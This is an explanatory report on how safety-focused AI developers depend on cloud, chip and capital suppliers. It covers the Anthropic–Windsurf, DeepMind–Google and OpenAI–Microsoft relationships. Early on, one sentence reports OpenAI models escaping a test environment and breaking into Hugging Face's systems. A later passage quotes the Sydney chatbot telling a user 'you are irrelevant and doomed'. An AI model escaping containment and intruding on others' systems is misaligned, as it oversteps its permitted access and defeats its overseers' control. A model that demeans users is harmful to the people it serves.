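# When safety-focused AI developers depend on less cautious suppliers and investors

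## What AI developers depend on, and how dependence becomes leverage

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both the models and the companies are called "frontier". Several of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said publicly that AI could cause severe harm and that they would give up some speed or revenue to make that less likely. They also need vast computing capacity (compute) and the money to pay for it. Much of both comes from companies and governments that weigh the risks differently, and some of those suppliers sell rival models. How carefully the frontier companies behave may therefore depend partly on what their suppliers and investors can make them do.

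### Who counts as cautious

A developer counts as safety-focused if it publicly commits to accept slower progress or lower revenue in order to reduce severe risks from its models. A company can meet this definition without keeping its commitment, and people disagree about what the evidence shows on whether a company has kept it. Companies usually apply the label to themselves first, and they have customers, recruits and regulators to impress. A critic can fairly answer that a company gives up nothing by making a promise until some decision tests it. OpenAI publishes safety commitments, yet in July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a dataset of who supplies and funds whom in the industry, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) counted 35 documents from 18 publishers about the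 incident. Some readers will conclude that OpenAI was careless, and others that it was at least testing for dangerous abilities.

"Less cautious" is even harder to define, because hardly anyone accepts the description. A chip maker that wants to sell in more countries than a developer would like can argue that wide sales make the world safer, and a defence ministry can regard a developer's limits on military use as the real danger. The label is meaningful only on a specific issue, where it means that the supplier accepts more risk than the developer says it would. The same supplier may be more cautious than the developer on another issue.

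### What a developer has to obtain

A critical input is something a developer needs to train or run its models and cannot quickly replace, such as chips, data centres, electricity or capital. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated the supply of these inputs is, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities also use. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four firms with equal shares score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table gives Akimitsu's figures as of July 2026.

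| Input | Leading suppliers | Share of the market | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63% together | 1,410 |
| AI accelerators (the chips that do the computing) | Nvidia | about 86% | not available |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | the whole market | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one accelerator | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
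| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |

Developers deal mostly with the first row of this chain, the cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity in their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. They rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and a smaller specialist, CoreWeave. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's machines.

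Akimitsu's moderate cloud HHI of 1,410 is based on revenue from all kinds of cloud services, and he labels it a stand-in for installed AI capacity. Ownership of the chips themselves appears more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Chips have few suppliers because making them is slow and difficult. One company makes the lithography machines, and a new chip plant takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Cloud computing has few suppliers mostly because of scale. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) points to fixed costs so large that they favour firms able to finance projects from their own funds or to reserve scarce capacity years ahead. The advantage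 then grows, because more compute gives better models, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for more compute.

With electricity, the obstacle is instead the wait for a grid connection. A typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years, up from less than two in 2008, and Akimitsu regards this as the constraint that increasingly determines who can build data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, concludes that power is unlikely to halt growth this decade. It projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that American construction can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. Both views can be right, because a country may have enough electricity in total while a particular developer has no connected site and must rent from someone who does.

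Capital is the least clear case. Cen and colleagues found that investment ties are spread more widely than any other kind they measured, with a concentration equivalent to about 83 equally active participants, compared with 18 for computing hardware. But they counted relationships, so a small venture investment counts as much as a multi-billion-dollar one. Few investors can make the large investments, and several of those are cloud providers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the resulting loop. A cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, the developer spends the money on compute, mostly from the same company, and the cloud company books the spending as revenue while its shares gain value. An investor that also sells to, buys from or competes with the company it funds is called a strategic investor. Microsoft and OpenAI are the clearest example. Cen and colleagues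 found investment links between them in all 48 months they covered, and supply links in 39. For a developer in that position, a dispute over funding can become a dispute over access to compute.

Losing an input harms a company differently from paying more for it. According to Akimitsu, if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Gallium, a metal that chips need and that China almost alone produces, makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a steep price rise has little effect, but a chip maker that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. AI developers are vulnerable to both losing compute and paying more for it, because they need it and it is one of their largest expenses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

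### Dependence before and after signing

Organisation theorists have studied this situation since the 1970s. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) is the standard statement of resource dependence theory, which explains how organisations respond to the outsiders whose resources they need. The theory takes its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. As *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) summarises it, A has power over B to the degree that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. A and B can each have a good deal of this power over the other. For example, a cloud company that has built a data centre for one large tenant depends on that tenant's business, while the tenant depends on the data centre.

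Pfeffer and Salancik also stressed that an organisation depends on many others at once, and that their demands conflict. When the organisation gives way to one, it can offer less to the rest. An AI developer may face an investor who wants faster growth, a government customer who wants fewer restrictions, and employees who joined because of its safety commitments.

Wry and colleagues reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the great majority cited it as a courtesy. Pfeffer himself complained that the theory had become a metaphor. Its specific predictions about mergers, alliances, shared directors and changes of chief executive have mostly held up, though. Wry and colleagues think its most useful part is the neglected method of starting with one issue, then working out who cares about it and what each of them controls. That is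 a sound way to approach a particular dispute, but it doesn't measure how much power a supplier has. Economics has a better tool for that.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analysed what economists now call the hold-up problem. A buyer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs a contract but only one afterwards, because it has built its business around that supplier. The supplier can then ask for new terms. The problem can therefore arise even in a market that a competition authority would consider healthy, such as a cloud market with an HHI of 1,410.

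Their example is a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and would earn $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere. Only one other publisher could use it where it stands, and that publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, since the owner has no better offer. The owner therefore risks losing $2,000 a day. Without the other publisher, the owner would risk losing $3,000 a day ($5,500 less the $1,500 running cost and the $1,000 from moving).

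The press owner can also pressure the publisher for more money, perhaps by inventing breakdowns, because a newspaper cannot skip an edition. Even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, because the newspaper would suffer long before a court could act. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can delay printing and use any press in the country, generally do not.

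AI developers need computing power both to train models and to serve paying users. A delay of some weeks in training is painful, especially in a race with other developers, but customers do not see it. They would notice an interruption in service immediately. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving its products, so a sudden loss of machines would disrupt its service at once. Switching providers is also slow. Marciniak notes that a customer faces heavy costs in switching once it has fitted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one provider.

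Klein and colleagues list four defences: owning the asset, signing a long contract, keeping standby facilities, or relying on the other side's wish for future business. A long contract gives less protection to a developer whose needs are growing quickly. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A developer that triples its needs every year has to go back to its suppliers every year for more capacity, however solid its existing leases are.

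### Comparing exit costs

Leverage is one party's power to change another's decisions because the other would lose more if their relationship ended. You can find out who has leverage by estimating what each party would lose between the end of the relationship and the day it found a replacement, then comparing the two losses.

In an invented example, a developer rents a data centre for $100 million a month. If the lease ended tomorrow, the developer would lose $150 million a month, even after saving the rent, and would need eight months to find equal capacity. Its exit cost is 8 × $150 million, or $1.2 billion. The supplier would lose $100 million a month in rent, save $10 million a month in running costs, and need two months to find a new tenant. Its exit cost is 2 × $90 million, or $180 million. The supplier has the leverage because its exit cost is about $1 billion lower.

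If the threat is believable, the developer is better off accepting any demand that costs it less than $1.2 billion. The supplier could, for example, demand that the developer drop a public position on regulation or release a model before the safety tests are complete. Either may cost the developer almost nothing in cash, so leverage from a property lease can influence decisions about safety.

The threat works only if the developer believes it. Ending the lease would cost the supplier $180 million and bring in nothing by itself, so the supplier needs another reason to do it, such as keeping a reputation for following through. Competition with the developer can also be a reason. If the supplier sells its own AI model and would earn $50 million a month in profit from customers who leave the developer, it would earn $400 million over eight months and be $220 million better off for ending the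 lease. Owning shares in the developer weakens this incentive, because the shares lose value when the developer loses business.

Small changes in the circumstances can turn the result around.

| Invented case | Developer's exit cost | Supplier's exit cost | Who has leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no notice | $1,200 million | $180 million | Supplier |
| A second supplier takes over most of the work at once and the rest after three months, so the developer loses only $50 million a month | $150 million | $180 million | Developer, narrowly |
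| The supplier must give nine months' notice, the developer one | $0 | $90 million | Developer |
| A glut of chips: the developer finds new capacity in one month, the supplier needs eight to find a tenant | $150 million | $720 million | Developer |

If both sides must give nine months' notice, both have time to find a replacement, so neither faces an exit cost and neither has leverage. A longer notice period favours the developer outright only when the supplier must give more notice than the developer, as in the table. The developer can then arrange new capacity before it gives notice, while the supplier gets one month's warning and loses one month's net rent.

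In the 2026 market, the first row probably best describes a developer with a single main supplier. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. But much of the rest belongs to the same few cloud companies, and a developer needs it in large connected blocks that other customers have not already reserved. Contracts as large as Anthropic's with Amazon and Google bind the supplier as well as the developer, which brings the relationship closer to the rows below. Outsiders can seldom be sure which row applies, because notice periods and penalties tend to be in private contracts, which Cen and colleagues name as a gap in their own data.

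### How influence travels, and what traces it leaves

The simplest way for a supplier or investor to use its leverage is to threaten openly to end a contract unless the developer changes a decision. Such a threat should leave evidence, such as a letter, a formal notice or a witness, and lawsuits tend to reveal it. The public record probably still undercounts threats, because developers have reason to complain publicly about the ones they resist and to keep quiet about the ones they give in to.

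When orders exceed the supply of chips, suppliers choose who waits, so they can favour some customers over others. This matters because, by one estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a single AI company may have between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time, leaving fewer for the others. A supplier can attribute any individual delay to logistics. Comparing order and delivery dates across customers, including the supplier's own AI laboratory, could reveal favouritism, but nothing close to that data is public. Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind's compute is equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, because it does not know how Google divides its machines between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

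Dependence can also give suppliers and investors a view of the developer's plans. A supplier can infer from a large order for capacity roughly when the next big training run will start and how big it will be. An investor may learn more. Cen and colleagues record that when ASML, the maker of lithography machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral AI in 2025, it also gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, with an advisory role on future strategy and technology. The arrangement may be harmless because ASML does not sell competing models, but it would be more worrying if a rival held the same seat. Contract clauses on information rights, and on barriers to sharing information between a supplier's cloud staff and its model builders, would show what the supplier is entitled to see. It is harder to establish whether the supplier uses what it sees, though a suspiciously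 timed rival product would be a hint.

Anticipatory restraint leaves the least evidence. A developer avoids a decision because a supplier or investor might object, even though nobody has made a threat. If executives decide for this reason not to publish a paper or testify for a bill, the decision looks the same as one made on the merits. Notes from the time or testimony from people who were in the room could reveal the reason. Without those, one can check whether the developer went quiet on an issue after signing with a supplier that cares about it, while similar developers without such a contract kept talking. Even then, the developer may simply have changed its mind.

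According to Wry and colleagues, Pfeffer and Salancik argued that managers interpret their surroundings through past experience and often misread them. Nervous managers at a developer may therefore avoid something its supplier would not have minded, and the supplier can then truthfully deny applying any pressure. So the lack of a recorded threat is weak evidence that a developer acts independently, and it is not evidence that the developer lacks independence.

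### When Anthropic was the supplier

Safety-focused companies also sell critical inputs. In early June 2025 Anthropic, which says it was founded to make AI safe, withdrew its Claude models from Windsurf. Windsurf's programming tool let customers choose among AI models and recommended Claude. Days earlier, news had leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) gives Windsurf's account. Anthropic cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models with less than a week's notice, although Windsurf had been willing to pay throughout. Windsurf could buy some access to the same models through other providers, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. It stopped offering the models to free users unless they brought their own Claude account key, and it cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5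 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports two reasons that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave for the cut. The main one was Windsurf's expected sale to OpenAI. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity while it waited for new machines from Amazon.

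Windsurf had much more to lose than Anthropic from the split. It had days to replace a product its customers wanted. Anthropic lost a paying customer, but capacity was scarce, so it could presumably serve other customers with the same machines straight away. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own programming tool, Claude Code. Neither Windsurf nor Kaplan mentioned any demand in their public accounts, so this was a withdrawal and not a threat. They didn't mention safety either. Going by both accounts, Anthropic used its position as any supplier might when a customer is about to join a competitor.

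OpenAI's $3 billion deal to buy Windsurf then collapsed in July, largely over concerns about what access Microsoft would have to Windsurf's technology, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). Microsoft was both a supplier to OpenAI and an investor in it. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and top researchers, and Cognition, another maker of AI programming tools, bought what was left.

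On 16 July, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, and TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported that Windsurf and Anthropic had renewed their partnership. Some of the new Amazon capacity may have arrived in those weeks, which would fit Kaplan's second reason. The timing fits his first reason better, because Anthropic resumed direct supply within weeks, once OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf.

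## DeepMind and Google: a safety-minded laboratory that sold itself

A developer that worries about losing its supplier can sell itself to that supplier. DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in January 2014. Its three founders had started it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and they presented themselves as taking the risks seriously. A year after the sale, they wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015) that they had been arguing for years that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI.

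### What the founders asked for

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind. In a February 2026 interview with Fortune, Demis Hassabis, the founder who led the company, discussed why he chose Google even though Facebook had offered more. Almost two years after the sale, an audience member told him that he had "taken the Yankee dollar". According to the Royal Television Society's report *Will smart machines out-create us?*, he replied that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there thought its ethics committee was a good idea. He added that DeepMind had already ruled out military and intelligence uses.

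Hassabis turned down a higher offer, which suggests that he wanted something besides money, but his reasons may have had as much to do with computing power as with ethics. AGI would need computing power that only a few technology giants had. This gave Google more leverage over him "than he might like to admit", according to TIME's 2025 interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

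The founders obtained two main conditions, an ethics board and a ban on military use. Outsiders know the ban only from paraphrases. In 2024 TIME described it as a promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military or surveillance purposes, while the magazine's 2025 interview mentions military or weapons purposes. A police surveillance system would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. The sale may have included other terms. Futurism, drawing on a report in 1843 Magazine, wrote that safeguards in the sale could leave AGI in the hands of Hassabis and his team if they ever built it.

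The founders had the most leverage before they signed, when they could still sell to Facebook. Afterwards, Google owned the company it had made the promises to, and a subsidiary cannot realistically sue its parent. The founders could protest or resign, but Google would keep the laboratory either way.

### The ethics board

The board met only once, according to TIME, and Google then replaced it with a company-wide ethics policy, the AI Principles. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026) suggests why the board got no further. Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a safety board meeting at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Mallaby's account, quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis believed the two men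 listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to double-cross him by helping to start OpenAI.

That is Hassabis's account. Musk had his own reason to distrust the arrangement, because Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, considered it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. If that report is fair, Page accepted far more risk than DeepMind's founders said they would. But according to Mallaby, the board broke down in a quarrel between DeepMind and its outside advisers before Google had done anything to weaken it. People with enough knowledge and standing to restrain Google tended to have AI ambitions of their own.

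### The talks about autonomy

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for a more independent legal form. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) describes two of their proposals, citing a Wall Street Journal report. One was a partial spinout, in which DeepMind would become a separate company and Google would keep only some of the shares, so it would have to take other shareholders into account. The other was a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. A non-profit has no shareholders to receive its profits, and its directors must serve its stated purpose, so Google would have become something closer to a funder or a customer.

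Google ended the talks in late April 2021 and kept full ownership. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

Google's reasons are partly guesswork. Fudzilla presumed that Google wanted control of the technology, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called key to the company's future. DeepMind's finances support this view. The Verge, in an article reproduced on techyes.pages.dev, put DeepMind's 2019 losses at £477 million, more than Google had reportedly paid for the company. It argued that Google could not grant DeepMind anything like non-profit status and still get its money's worth.

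An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to cover such losses and supply its computers. If Google had stayed on only as the funder, it would have kept a good deal of leverage, but it would have had to threaten to withdraw money or computers, rather than simply refusing as it could as the owner.

Hassabis has since played down the value of such structures. He told Mallaby that DeepMind had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning it would not depend on anyone's good faith, but that this is very difficult in practice. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, in a passage that williamkiely quotes on LessWrong. He thought a board probably would not do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". He may be right, and a board that meets only once certainly can't protect anyone. But DeepMind never got to try a board that could overrule Google, and Hassabis has an obvious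 reason to think little of such a board, since he tried to get one and failed.

### From no military use to any lawful use

Google loosened the restriction on military work in steps.

| Year | Rule | Military use that it excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Promise to DeepMind's founders | All of it, by TIME's account |
| 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms |
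| 2025 | Revised AI Principles | Nothing by name |
| 2026 | Pentagon contract for Google's Gemini models | Nothing that is lawful |

The 2018 principles came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google gave up the contract (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google then promised not to pursue weapons or any other technology meant mainly to injure people, according to Data Center Dynamics. This was a new limit for Google as a whole, but it was weaker than the 2014 promise covering DeepMind. TIME points out that Google could still sell AI to armed forces, and could accept some harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to customers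 that included Israel's Ministry of Defense. The founders' condition had therefore lapsed in practice before Google formally withdrew any pledge.

One of those sales was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to Israel. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), neither company may shut down its services there or deny them to particular government bodies. Google says the contract is not for sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Even so, Google made a firmer promise to Israel than to DeepMind's founders, because Israel is an outside customer that can enforce the contract.

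In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google did this to avoid falling behind in the AI race. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models used across Google's products. After the merger, a rule covering only DeepMind's technology would have been hard to apply, since Google no longer kept that technology separate.

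On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced it with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Hassabis defended the revision in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that anyone in government asked for the change. Senator Markey's office, in a letter on the revision, called Google's remaining commitment to "pursue AI responsibly" vague.

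In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Under that wording, the limits on use depend mostly on the law.

### What DeepMind gained

The sale gave DeepMind the money and computing capacity it most needed. Google covered losses that would have bankrupted most start-ups, and DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, did not have to seek more capacity from outside suppliers every year. That security probably helped it pursue slow scientific work such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel prize for it in 2024. DeepMind's supply is still limited, because Google also needs its computers for its own products and for cloud customers, including DeepMind's rival Anthropic.

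The other supposed gain, influence over how Google handles AI safety, is harder to check. Google's leaders did accept the founders' conditions in 2014, and after the merger Hassabis ran the company's main AI laboratory, which has published a safety framework. In July 2026 he proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests before selling in the United States. Google's ownership has therefore not stopped him from publicly supporting regulation that would bind Google. But the rule would bind Google's American rivals equally, so Google could let him propose it fairly comfortably.

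Military policy is a better test because the founders' terms conflicted with Google's commercial interests there. Google's interests prevailed, and Hassabis signed the blog post justifying the decision. The post doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about what democracies need or was defending a decision he could not stop.

Personal influence also depends on who holds the job. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years, took over and reports to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, presented the move as a way for Hassabis to spend his time shaping the future of AGI. He may gain influence over public policy, but he no longer oversees the development of Gemini.

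### Staff as the remaining source of pressure

As DeepMind's owner, Google could make these decisions without threatening it. Google ended the talks, merged the laboratories, rewrote the principles and signed the contracts. Comparing what each side would lose by leaving explains little about this relationship, because DeepMind cannot leave. Its employees are free to go, and they have tried to put pressure on Google themselves.

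In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to cut off military users and create a body to keep them out. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. By August, Google had met none of the demands, four people told TIME. One employee told the magazine that military work "isn't really our decision any more". In February 2025, Google deleted the principles that had supported Ibrahim's answer.

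The 2026 Pentagon contract set off a larger protest, in which more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against it. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that others had resigned too. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff, a real concession that did not change the contracts.

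Resignations can hurt Google. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some company sources attributed partly to low morale, and that several top researchers had left for competitors. It is unclear how many of those researchers objected to military work. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. Those who object also have fewer alternative employers, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have agreed to similar Pentagon contracts.

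Some staff have turned to a union instead. In a spring 2026 vote among DeepMind's members of the Communication Workers Union, 98% backed a bid for recognition. After talks with management stalled, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the UK body that handles such disputes, according to WIRED reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith. By 1 December, Steinhorn (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026) expected a vote soon among about 1,200 London employees. The organisers want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance and to let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also want an independent ethics body, which the founders thought they had secured in 2014.

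## OpenAI and Microsoft: the board that could not dismiss its chief executive

DeepMind's managers wanted a legal structure that would let someone other than Google decide how to use their AI. OpenAI had such a structure from the start. Its founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, and the non-profit's board kept control when OpenAI began to take investors' money. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive. Five days later he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had lost their seats.

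Much of what outsiders know about the episode comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the non-profit's mission. Executives from both companies testified under oath, and the court released many of their emails and text messages. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and cautions that they are a partial record, because Musk's side chose them to support its claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits of his claims.

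### What Microsoft's money bought

OpenAI could at first choose among suppliers. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon's cloud, then moved to Microsoft when Altman negotiated $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 Microsoft declined to supply the machines for OpenAI's project to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2 because it would have lost too much money, so OpenAI went to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips, but OpenAI had little reason to do otherwise while it could easily switch suppliers.

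OpenAI gave up that freedom in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for becoming its exclusive cloud provider and receiving a commercial licence to its technology. Much of the investment would therefore come back as payments for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected Azure revenue to far exceed any return on the shares. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It also gave OpenAI reduced prices on computing early on, according to testimony reported by Quartz (2026).

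OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company beneath the non-profit to accept outside capital. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, and the non-profit was to benefit from anything beyond it. Hood thought the limit so high that it was not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Microsoft also gained a veto over mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 listed these among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. GeekWire's account of the list doesn't include the choice of chief executive, and the board dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft.

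The most unusual term limited Microsoft's licence to technology that fell short of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. On paper this was a strong safeguard, since the non-profit could deny its largest investor access to new models just as they became most valuable and perhaps most dangerous.

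The AGI clause was a weaker safeguard than it looked. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) relays a report that the two companies agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test protects the investors' money and has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

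Microsoft's funding also affected what OpenAI worked on. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft investing. In her 2022 notes, she described this target as the most-cited goal inside the company that year. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. Altman was a willing partner, and had told Microsoft during the 2021 negotiations that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

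Microsoft was also becoming dependent on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire's report from the trial. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion invested. By the time of the crisis, each company would have lost a great deal if the other had ended the partnership.

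### The tests in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models for major risks before release. Microsoft said in a 2023 policy statement that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. A joint review protects the public only if neither company can skip it when rushing to release a model.

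Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, he said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, months before its public release. Kokotajlo had also heard that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after it received reports of Bing behaving strangely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

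Microsoft certainly ran a test. Fortune (2023) found a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, from a user in India who said a chatbot named Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. It is less clear which model Sydney was running on. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. That is consistent with Shaw's denial for the first tests, but it doesn't establish which model Microsoft was using two years later.

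Testimony at the 2026 trial supports Kokotajlo. According to CryptoRank, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She thought the model posed no major risk and worried mainly about the precedent. Neither is an ideal witness, since neither worked for Microsoft and Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues had said. Their version still seems more likely than Shaw's, because Campbell repeated the central claim under oath.

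If they are right, the inaction at OpenAI deserves as much attention as the test. The companies had been negotiating the $10 billion investment since the summer of 2022, and a public quarrel over Bing could have put it at risk. It is plausible that people at OpenAI kept quiet to protect the deal, but no document or witness has confirmed this. Altman, like Microsoft, was accused of trying to avoid the board. According to Futurism, Murati testified that he once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass it.

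### Five days in November

The directors had several complaints about Altman, and his handling of safety was only one of them. Helen Toner, a director, testified that there was no single cause, and Fortune (2026) reports that she cited a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". She and another director, Tasha McCauley, had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. The board also believed that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a retrospective on the company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

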